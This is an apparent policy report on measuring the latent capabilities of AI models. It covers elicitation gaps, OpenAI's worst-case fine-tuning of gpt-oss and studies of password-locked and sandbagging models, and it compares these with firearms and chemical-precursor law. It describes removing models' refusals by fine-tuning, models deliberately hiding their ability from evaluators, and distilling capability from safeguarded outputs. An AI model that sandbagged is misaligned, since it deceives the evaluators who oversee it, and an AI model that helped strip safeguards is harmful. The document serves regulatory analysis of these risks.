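Their example of tool use is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train. If Toolformer's original training took 1,000 units of computing, learning to use the tools took about 1 more, and training GPT-3 took about 20,000. On these tests, 1 unit of fine-tuning improved performance at least as much as 19,000 more units of ordinary training would have. The gain is "more than 20" because a model without tools would have had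 to be better than GPT-3 to match Toolformer.

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some techniques raised the cost of using the model instead of the cost of training it. Generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and having a second model pick the best was worth more than 26 times the training compute, but it made each final answer about 200 times as expensive. That might be too expensive for a company with millions of users but acceptable to someone who needs a single good answer.

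The study covers models from the early 2020s. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so adding them afterwards gains less. Davidson and colleagues worked from other papers' results rather than running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also specific to a task, so a calculator, for example, doesn't help a model write an essay.

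The unit still roughly shows how much Executive Order 14110's interim threshold of 10^26 operations could miss. If a technique had a gain of 20 on a task, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would perform that task like one trained with 10^26.

### Elicitation gaps in recent models

Much of the recent measurement concerns the simple technique of letting the model work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six leading models far more tokens than published tests usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The researchers then compared the models' scores at the usual token limit with those at the larger one.

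| Test | Usual limit (upper end), tokens | Larger limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
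| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems and has a spread of plus or minus 11 points. The software tests gained little because their usual token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends partly on how restrictive the first test was. On HealthBench, however, more tokens made almost no difference even though the usual limit was very low.

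Repeated submissions raised scores on all five tests, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25 points when the software indicated whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates the practical benefit, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and a real user might not know which answer to trust.

Hacking suits this approach well because an attack on a computer usually either works or fails visibly. AISI measures cyber ability by a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million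 tokens. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure caused only by the token limit.

AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a fixed token limit may understate each new generation's capability by more than it did the last one's. As tokens get cheaper, the same money buys a longer run, so latent capability at a given price can rise even if nobody invents a new technique.

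More elaborate software does not always help, however. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, normally uses fairly simple scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared them with two commercial coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. When the results were repeatedly resampled, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Companies design these tools for use with a person who checks in from time to time, so they may do better in ordinary work. Still, a regulator need not assume that every sophisticated scaffold would greatly improve a model's performance.

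Readers of published evaluations often can't tell how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Among papers on such models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether the mode was on. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of testing, although a hosted model can change from month to month. The researchers used an AI model to extract these details, and checked a sample against other AI models because they could not afford human coders on that scale.

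The audit covered academic papers, so it doesn't show how well laboratories document their own tests for dangerous capabilities. Regulators should still be careful with the literature. About half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and a claim that AI cannot do something may rest on an old model with its reasoning switched off.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes their study, which comes close to measuring latent capability as the earlier formula defines it, with a stated budget and threshold.

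The assumed attacker had technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

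The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then made a biology version and a cybersecurity version. They trained the biology version with reinforcement learning on specialist questions, which it could use a web browser to answer. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

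They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already placed below High. In biology, they also compared them with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with scores from human experts. The expert scores below come partly from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
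|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | 63% (strong individual), 80% (consensus) | between the two | 1 point above | level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (strong individual) | below | below | clearly above |

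The released model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. On the tests closest to practical laboratory work, even the fine-tuned model fell short of the experts. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity than in biology. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from the browser, but the original model had never refused the cyber tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. On professional-level challenges the gain was within the margin of error, and in the model card the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without help. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several next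 steps, but neither added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but it would probably deter an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field and added little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models. The second conclusion is better supported. The researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools, which favored gpt-oss in the comparison, and it still wasn't far ahead. Because they skipped these steps, they did not learn how capable the other models could become.

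The first conclusion depends on how thorough the attempt was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and their training sets were small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not test AI self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was too far from the threshold for fine-tuning to matter. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and none measured whether a novice using the model could carry out laboratory work.

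Outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio, made 22 recommendations about the study, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined one urgent request to let the model choose the best of several attempts in all the tests, because it expected little gain. That may have been right, since having the model vote among many answers had not improved its biology scores. Even so, the study gives only a lower bound on what its imagined attacker could do.

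### How far to trust a failed attempt

If a team tries hard to draw out an ability from a model and fails, either the model lacks the ability or the team's methods were too weak. Researchers can tell these cases apart by hiding an ability they know a model has and checking which methods recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained small, now dated models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains so little information. Fine-tuning on examples from a weaker model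 recovered only part of the ability, however many examples the researchers used.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to tell whether an answer is right. It often worked, but it did poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. Reinforcement learning therefore has the least to reward when a model scores near 0%, as on OpenAI's simulated networks.

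*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a contest. It used the same kind of lock, which Hofstätter and colleagues had also studied in 2025. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging (deliberately hiding their true ability), and a second team had to identify those two. Using prompting, transcripts and readings of the models' internal signals, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When the rules allowed training, it classified two correctly.

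Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. This is a problem for someone investigating deception. It matters less under a standard based on latent capability, which would cover any model that reached the threshold, whether or not it had been sandbagging.

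Teaching the models not to refuse did not restore the hidden ability, and neither did training them on tasks where they were not underperforming. A laboratory that removes refusals and then sees a low score has therefore not ruled out a hidden ability. To do so, it would need to train the model on correct examples of the dangerous task. For the most dangerous tasks, such examples may not exist, or nobody may be willing to write them.

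These locks are artificial, and both groups warn that real hidden abilities may be harder to recover. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that newer test models already resist more methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a test model meant to be harder to unlock. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) considers whether a model might also recognise this kind of training and resist it.

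A failed attempt to draw out an ability is some evidence that the model lacks it if the same team, using the same methods, can recover a known ability of a similar kind from a locked copy of the model. Without this control, a regulator knows only that one team did not succeed. Even with it, the result covers only abilities that the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their experiments don't measure what new tools or further teaching could add.

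### Other models as a resource

People modifying a model can get some of the capability they add from other AI models. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a weaker open-weight model on outputs that a stronger model's safeguards permitted could close about 40% of the capability gap between them.

A model's latent capabilities therefore depend on which other models are available. An open-weight model released in 2025 may become more dangerous in 2027 because another company has launched a better hosted model, even though the older model's weights and its developer's conduct have not changed. In the earlier formula, the new model enlarges $A$, the set of possible modifications, and may make some existing modifications easier.

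The comparison can shift even during a single assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, and the company had to add them to its comparison. A standard could forbid testers to use other models, which would make results easier to repeat but would leave out help that a real attacker can get. If the standard allows other models, each result needs a date and a list of the models the testers used.

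## Firearms law: when a weapon is "readily" converted

American legislators faced a version of this problem long before it arose for AI. Federal firearms law covers some objects that don't yet fire, and some guns that don't yet fire automatically, if a person could "readily" make them do so. Congress didn't define the word, and judges have spent half a century deciding how much work a conversion can take and still count. Their decisions show how courts interpret a word like "easily" when they have to apply it to real objects.

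### Why the law covers unfinished weapons

The National Firearms Act of 1934 restricts machine guns, among other weapons, and makes it a crime to possess an unregistered one. Its definition of a machine gun now includes any weapon that shoots, is designed to shoot or "can be readily restored" to shoot automatically. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers ordinary guns and requires companies that make, import or sell them to hold a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds, keep sales records and put serial numbers on their guns. It defines a firearm as a weapon that fires, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire. The frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, also counts as a firearm by itself.

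If these laws covered only finished guns, a company could avoid them by leaving the last step to the customer. Some companies did this by selling kits of parts without licences, background checks or serial numbers, on the theory that a kit isn't a firearm. According to the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), law-enforcement agencies sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

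The kits became practical because 3D printing and reinforced plastics made it cheaper to build a reliable gun at home. In 1968 the equipment, materials and designs cost far too much for most people. As the cost fell, the range of things a person could readily convert grew, even though the wording of the act didn't change. The cost of removing a model's safety training has fallen in a similar way, but faster.

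### A rifle that took six hours

The fullest account of "readily" comes from *United States v. One TRW, Model M14* (2006), a decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The manufacturer had built the rifle in that case to fire only one shot for each pull of the trigger, using cut-up pieces of M-14s, military rifles that the government classes as machine guns. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the firearms laws, seized the rifle from its owner, William Alverson, an expert gunsmith.

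An ATF officer estimated that converting the rifle to fire automatically would take about 45 minutes. Alverson's expert estimated two to three hours with handmade parts, or four to six hours to meet the manufacturer's standard. The judges assumed six hours, the figure most favourable to Alverson, and still ruled by two to one that the rifle was a machine gun.

They started from dictionary definitions of "readily", such as "reasonably fast" and "without much difficulty", and concluded that the word is relative. The process has to be fairly quick, easy and efficient, but it need not be the quickest or easiest. They then gathered eight factors from earlier cases.

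| Factor | What a court looks at |
|---|---|
| Time | How long the work takes |
| Ease | How difficult it is |
| Expertise | The knowledge and skill it requires |
| Equipment | The tools it requires |
| Availability | How easily a person can get any missing parts |
| Expense | What it costs |
| Scope | How much of the weapon has to change |
| Feasibility | Whether the work would ruin the weapon or make it malfunction |

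The court did not rank the factors or set a limit for any of them. It compared Alverson's rifle with weapons that other courts had already ruled on. The table below lists those cases by date and adds two figures from *VanDerStok*. The starter gun and the parts kit fall under the 1968 act, and the other weapons fall under the law on machine guns.

| Weapon | Work required | Readily converted or restored? |
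|---|---|---|
| *Woodlan* (1976) | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Parts kit in *VanDerStok* (2025) | 21 minutes, common tools | Yes |
| Starter gun in *Mullins* (2006) | Under an hour, no special knowledge | Yes |
| *Catanzaro* (1973) | 1 hour, $15 of parts | Yes |
| *One TRW* (2006) | Up to 6 hours | Yes |
| *Smith* (1973) | 8-hour working day in a properly equipped machine shop | Yes |
| *Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980) | 4 to more than 30 hours, expert gunsmith, tools costing up to $65,000 | No |

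Time alone doesn't explain these results. A court accepted eight hours in *Smith*, while the range in *Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980) started at four. Those guns came from a museum collection. Nobody could find some of the essential parts in the United States, and the work might have destroyed the guns or injured whoever fired them. Nearly every factor weighed against calling the guns readily convertible, so the case was easy and gives little help with a weapon that takes an hour to convert but requires a rare skill.

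A second case, *F.J. Vollmer Company v. Higgins* (1994), went against the government for a different reason. Another appeals court rejected ATF's view that a receiver that was once part of a machine gun remains a machine gun forever. The manufacturer had altered the receiver, and ATF had made no findings that anyone could restore it. Classifying a weapon therefore requires evidence of what a person could do with it now, not just its history.

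Courts also disagree about whose skill counts. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit considered what the particular defendant knew about converting guns. The Sixth Circuit asked what skill the job required, and remarked that considering the owner's skill would only have hurt Alverson, given his trade. In *Aguilar-Espinosa* (1999), a Florida district court imagined a "reasonably skilled and informed" worker, not necessarily an expert, with tools common among such workers, and ruled out the resources of a master machinist. The Sixth Circuit dismissed that definition as impressionistic, but it was more definite than the eight factors because it specified the kind of worker and tools to consider.

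### The car and the skateboard

The Sixth Circuit compared a car with a skateboard to explain why a rifle that takes six hours to restore could still be "readily" restored. It reasoned that most people would call a car readily restorable if the work took ten hours and $500, but would not say the same of a skateboard that needed as much time and money. The judges concluded that a court has to consider the kind of object, and mainly its complexity, before deciding whether the work is small, so six hours may be little work for something as complex as a rifle.

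The red-teamer who removed the refusals from Kimi K2.5 needed about ten hours and under $500 of computing, almost exactly what the court allowed for its car. A leading model is far more complex than a car, so this was clearly a ready conversion by the court's reasoning.

But comparing the conversion time with the rifle's complexity is a poor way to judge danger. The comparison fits how people use the word "readily", and an owner may deserve some notice that his rifle is nearly a machine gun. The harm, though, depends on whether someone who wants a machine gun can spend six hours converting a rifle, however complex the rifle is. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would set a larger modification budget for a model that cost more to build. A $1 million modification would look small beside a system that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and large beside a cheap model with the same dangerous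 ability. An AI standard would do better to base its modification budget on what likely attackers can afford, and apply the same budget to every model.

Judge Griffin, who dissented, thought the majority had lost sight of the word's ordinary meaning. The dictionaries he cited defined "readily" as promptly, or without much difficulty, and he wrote that it "defies common sense" to apply it to four to six hours of expert work. He preferred the Florida court's definition. He also pointed to cases in which conversion took two minutes, or an hour and $15. The majority replied that none of those courts had claimed to set the outer limit. Time has supported Griffin's broader complaint that a word defined by so many elements can keep expanding in meaning.

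The outcome also depended on the burden of proof. The government needed to show only probable cause, after which Alverson had to prove that the rifle was not a machine gun. He had a letter from the manufacturer describing a modification that supposedly made conversion impossible without ruining the receiver. The majority thought the letter was too weak to justify a trial, especially since his own expert had said that the conversion would take a few hours. A developer's assurance that its safeguards are permanent calls for the same caution.

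### The kit that took 21 minutes

ATF wrote much of *One TRW* into a national rule in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) reports that the rule defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", the Sixth Circuit's wording. The rule also lists the same eight factors. It applied the definition to parts kits and to unfinished frames and receivers. Raw material, such as a block of metal or liquid plastic, became a regulated part only when it was "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished piece of a weapon.

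Gun manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *VanDerStok*. Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven of the nine justices, focused mainly on one product, a pistol kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit finished a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from public YouTube videos.

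To fall under the act, the kit had to be a weapon and had to be readily convertible. On the first requirement, Gorsuch reasoned that people often call an unfinished object by the name of the finished one when its purpose is obvious, as when someone who buys a flat-packed table from IKEA says he bought a table. On the second, he compared the kit with starter guns, which the act expressly lists as weapons. Starter guns fire blanks at sporting events, and someone without special knowledge can convert one in under an hour with everyday tools. Congress must have thought they were readily convertible, so a kit that takes no more time, skill or equipment must be too.

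This method is simpler than weighing eight factors because it only requires comparing an item with one known object. Its weakness is that it can't show that an item isn't covered. Anything as easy to convert as a starter gun is covered, but the comparison doesn't settle whether a kit that takes three hours is.

The justices did not settle how unfinished a kit or frame can be before the 1968 act no longer covers it. The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, arguing that the act could never reach any kit or any unfinished frame, so one clear example was enough to defeat their argument. Gorsuch compared the remaining question to the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed, and left it for later cases. He also left open whether ATF may take into account the jigs (guides that hold a part in place or steer a tool), tools and instructions sold with an unfinished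 frame.

Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result but conceded that the line was "not entirely clear". He was partly reassured because most violations are crimes only if the person knew the conduct was illegal. Justice Sotomayor was less worried, since a manufacturer in doubt can send its product to ATF and ask.

Justice Thomas, in dissent, argued that an object that must be converted into a weapon is not yet a weapon. Congress had applied "readily" to weapons but not to frames and receivers, and as recently as 2021 ATF had told a court that this difference mattered. He also feared that the government could use the same reasoning to treat the AR-15, the most popular rifle in America, as an unfinished machine gun. Gorsuch answered that a different statute, with different wording, covers machine guns.

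Thomas's objection to considering instructions is the most useful part of his dissent for AI. He reproduced ATF photographs of two unfinished receivers that were alike in the relevant areas, one of them sold with a jig and drill bits. Only the one sold with the tools counted as a firearm under the rule, and Thomas did not see how objects placed beside a piece of metal could change what the metal was. His objection is persuasive as a reading of "receiver", but the jig does change how soon the buyer has a gun, and a standard based on ease of conversion has to take that into account.

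Justice Alito dissented separately on narrower grounds. He agreed that the 1968 act covered the two products Gorsuch had discussed, which he called extreme cases, but doubted that a rule should be upheld just because it was valid for a few examples.

### The ruling of August 2026

In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled in *Defense Distributed v. Blanche* that the rule's two central definitions were unconstitutional. Josh C reports in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* that both sides agreed the Supreme Court had left the constitutional questions open. O'Connor held that the rule violated the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, and was too vague for the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair notice of what the law forbids.

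O'Connor objected that the eight-factor method is vague. The list is open-ended, so ATF may consider other things, and there is no threshold for how the factors add up. He wrote that the test comes down to "guesswork and intuition". He had the same complaint about "clearly identifiable", because an object becomes regulated at some unknown point between a block of metal and a finished gun. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) notes that he also thought this vagueness gave the agency too much discretion over whom to pursue.

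The ruling protects only Defense Distributed, a company known for its 3D-printed gun designs, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and it applies to only four of the company's products. The rule remains in force for everyone else, and an appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit. ATF has proposed ending the rule's requirement that dealers keep records indefinitely, as part of the 2026 reform package summarised in *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*. That proposal would not change the meaning of "readily".

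Other judges had found such wording too vague before O'Connor did. Knighton (2026), in *Frame and Receiver Ruling May Have Ramifications Beyond 'Ghost Guns'*, quotes the lawyer Stephen Halbrook on a case he litigated in the Sixth Circuit in 1998. The court struck down a city's ban on certain parts that "may be readily assembled" into an assault weapon, because a person of average intelligence could not tell which combinations it covered. Eight years later the same circuit applied "readily restored" to Alverson's rifle without much difficulty. The two decisions concern different laws, but a drafter could not safely use them to predict how the next court will treat "readily".

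### California's narrower wording

California took another approach in 2025 with AB 1127, a law aimed at pistols that people can turn into machine guns. The law names a design feature, a cross-shaped ("cruciform") trigger bar, instead of giving officials factors to weigh. It covers a pistol with that part if someone can convert it "by hand or with common household tools", and state regulations define those tools.

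A manufacturer can check the first condition from its own drawings and the second with basic tools. It can also change the design and have the new version retested, so it benefits from making conversion harder. Executive Order 14110 did not similarly reward developers for strengthening their safeguards.

Wording this clear can leave gaps. If a pistol with a different trigger bar proved just as easy to convert, the law wouldn't cover it until the legislature acted, whereas ATF could apply its factors to a new product the day it went on sale. Despite the clear wording, gun-rights groups including the National Rifle Association challenged AB 1127 in federal court in October 2025, arguing that the Second Amendment protects pistols in such common use.

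### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The eight factors are a good checklist for anyone defining a modification budget. Most of them match resources that such a budget would limit. Availability of parts, for example, corresponds to access to training data. Feasibility also has a counterpart, since Hossain and colleagues ignored any tampering that reduced a model's general ability by more than a tenth, much as a court would disregard a conversion that wrecks the gun. But O'Connor's ruling suggests that a list is not enough, particularly where breaking the rule is a crime. Each factor needs a limit, or the rule needs a reference case like the starter gun.

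A reference toolkit should also work for AI. With California's household tools and the Florida court's ordinary worker, people can test whether a weapon can be converted instead of arguing about the word "readily". The AI equivalent might be a published list of fine-tuning software, a fixed amount of rented computing and a modifier with a stated level of training. Somebody would have to revise the list often, because AI methods change much faster than household tools.

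It makes sense to judge a model, like a pistol kit, together with the instructions that come with it. A developer that publishes fine-tuning code and a guide along with its weights has made modification easier, and a tester should use both. Still, the person who assembled the pistol kit learned how from YouTube. If good instructions are already public, it hardly matters whether the developer supplied them, so a standard should take into account everything an outsider can readily find.

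The comparison with firearms fails for open-weight models because they can be copied. Six hours of work on Alverson's rifle would have produced one machine gun, and a second would have taken about six hours more. Once one person has modified an open-weight model, everyone else can download the result. If 10,000 people download a model that took six hours to modify, the labour comes to about two seconds per person. Courts can sensibly ask what an ordinary worker could do to a gun because each owner has to do the work or pay for it. For an open-weight model, the relevant skill is that of the most capable person willing to share the result. A hosted model is closer to the gun because people can't share a modified copy without the weights, though they can share a jailbreak until the company blocks it.

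Digital gun files are a closer parallel because they can be copied as easily as model weights. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for New Jersey upheld the dismissal of a constitutional challenge to a state law on such files, according to AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026). But each user needs a printer, material and some time to make a gun from the files, whereas a modified model needs only a computer that can run it.

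Two other differences make the AI problem harder. Gorsuch could rely on the word "weapon", which keeps pipes and nail guns out of the 1968 act however easily someone might adapt them. A general-purpose model has no such obvious purpose, so the performance threshold alone has to separate dangerous models from merely adaptable ones. An examiner can also test-fire a finished pistol, while testers of a modified model get a score on a proxy test and have to argue about how much real danger it represents.

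## Drug and chemical controls: when a precursor is easy to recover

A *precursor* is a chemical used to make another chemical. Many precursors of illegal drugs, explosives and chemical weapons are also used in paint, medicine, fertiliser and cleaning products. If a government controls only the pure precursor, a trafficker can extract it from an ordinary product. But if the government controls every product that contains a trace, its rules will also cover shops that sell paint. Regulators therefore have to decide how hard a precursor must be to recover before a product containing it can be exempt, much as an AI regulator has to decide how hard an ability must be to bring out. Firearms law left that kind of question to a list of factors, whereas chemical regulators mostly use numerical limits, backed by a test of how easily the precursor can be recovered.

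### The 1988 drug convention

The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking lists precursors in two tables. Article 12 requires governments to monitor international trade in these chemicals and allow for their seizure when there is enough evidence that someone intends to make drugs with them (UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 1988). Before a chemical is added to a table, an expert board must find that traffickers use it often and that the resulting drugs cause problems serious enough to justify international action. The board also considers lawful industry's need for the chemical and how easily traffickers or industry could switch to another. A UN commission then decides by a two-thirds vote.

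The last paragraph of the article exempts pharmaceutical preparations, and also other preparations if the listed chemicals in them "cannot be easily used or recovered by readily applicable means". This is more specific than "could be easily modified" in Executive Order 14110, because it covers the means as well as the ease. A product is arguably exempt if recovering the chemical requires rare equipment, even if recovery would be simple for someone who had it. But the convention doesn't define the means or specify who must be able to apply them readily, and a criminal organisation with a factory can readily use methods that an amateur can't.

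An earlier draft from the United Nations (1988) would have exempted more products, including any from which nobody could readily recover enough to make a significant quantity of drugs. The final text omits that exemption, which seems sensible because a trafficker could buy many packets and recover a little from each. On a plain reading, though, the final text exempts medicines however easily someone could recover the ingredient. Exempting a whole category is simple, but it works only while traffickers ignore that category.

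### American limits on mixtures

The US rule splits the convention's test in two. A mixture must be hard to use directly in making an illegal drug, and the listed chemical must be hard to recover from it. The first condition matters because a drug-maker may be able to use some mixtures as they are. AI models present a similar problem, since Kaunismaa and colleagues were able to exploit a stronger model without defeating its safeguards.

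Most companies never have to argue about either condition, because a mixture is automatically exempt if it contains no more of the chemical than a published limit. *Exempt chemical mixtures*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets limits from 0.1% for N-methylephedrine to 80% for red phosphorus, with 20% the most common. Of the 42 entries on List I, the more tightly controlled of the two lists, 19 have no exempt concentration. Some whole categories are also exempt, such as finished paints that need nothing added except perhaps a thinner.

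The limits are partly a compromise with industry. For one group of products, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2003) considered a limit of 2% but found that it would burden manufacturers too heavily. It chose 5%, which it thought would still make the products unlikely sources of ingredients for methamphetamine. DEA has since become stricter about some ingredients, and the current table has no exempt concentration for ephedrine or pseudoephedrine.

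For several chemicals in the table, a solution in water or another inert liquid doesn't count as a mixture, so a company can't escape the controls by diluting the product. Some limits apply to the total of several related chemicals, so a company can't escape them by keeping the amount of each one low. A filter that comes with an open-weight model is like the added water, because a user can easily remove it.

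In a final rule on mixtures, DEA acknowledged that concentrations and categories alone could not identify every mixture that deserved an exemption, so it lets manufacturers apply for one. According to eCFR's *Exemption of chemical mixtures; application*, the applicant must disclose the mixture's complete composition, describe how its properties differ from those of the listed chemical, and explain how it meets both conditions. DEA can ask for more evidence and need not accept an incomplete application. By July 2026, it had exempted about 45 products or product groups made by 12 manufacturers, including a hoof dressing, a baby cough syrup and a shoe insole.

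An exemption covers one company's product. A competitor with the same formula has to apply separately, and a manufacturer that changes its formula must notify DEA at least 30 days before selling the new version. DEA can end the exemption if it finds that people are diverting the product to drug-making. People who traffic illegally in the chemical inside an exempt product can still face prosecution.

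The regulation doesn't prescribe a laboratory test for recovery or define "readily", so the application process is still open to argument. But few products depend on that process, and an applicant who can't make a convincing case remains under the ordinary controls.

### Chemical weapons

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons largely by purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and their type and quantity fit that purpose. A tonne of a chemical may therefore be lawful at a factory that uses a tonne a month but unlawful in the hands of someone with no permitted use for it. The ban also covers chemicals invented after governments signed the treaty.

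Inspectors can't choose which factories to visit by intention alone, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules. These identify the chemicals that need checking and, according to an OPCW handbook, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Under the criteria in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 includes chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and others with closely related structures and properties. These have little or no permitted use, according to the WTO's guide to export rules. Schedule 2 includes precursors that can be used in the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical. Schedule 3 includes former weapons, and precursors important for making chemicals on the other lists. Whether a plant must declare its work depends on the chemical's schedule and how much of it the plant handles.

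The treaty requires declarations for weak mixtures of Schedule 2 chemicals where the "ease of recovery" and total weight of the chemical pose a risk. This describes the danger well, but governments could not apply it consistently without more guidance. In 1999 they were using different national rules, according to OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations, Including in Mixtures* (1999). The member states agreed then that a declaration should depend on both amount and concentration, but postponed setting the concentration limit.

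They settled it for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, known as Schedule 2A, ten years later in OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009):

| Share of the chemical in the mixture | Declaration required? |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | No |
| More than 1%, up to 10% | Only if the annual amount reaches the higher threshold used for inspections |
| More than 10% | If the annual amount exceeds the ordinary declaration threshold |

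Countries have taken even longer to put the guidelines into national law. Fourteen years after the guidelines were adopted, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered the American threshold to bring it closer to them. In July 2025, the OPCW was still surveying other countries on their implementation (*Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4*, 2025).

The new limits are easy to check, but they no longer measure how easily the chemical can be recovered. A mixture with 0.9% of the chemical needs no declaration, however easy it is to separate. A drafter who replaces a vague test with a number should expect some such mistakes and, given the delay, should probably choose the number before the law takes effect.

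### Explosives precursors in the European Union

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) sets concentration limits that depend on the buyer. Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide at up to 12%. A member state may license private individuals to buy it at up to 35%, and only professional users may have anything stronger. For some other chemicals, private buyers can't get a licence to exceed the basic limit, which is 40% for sodium chlorate.

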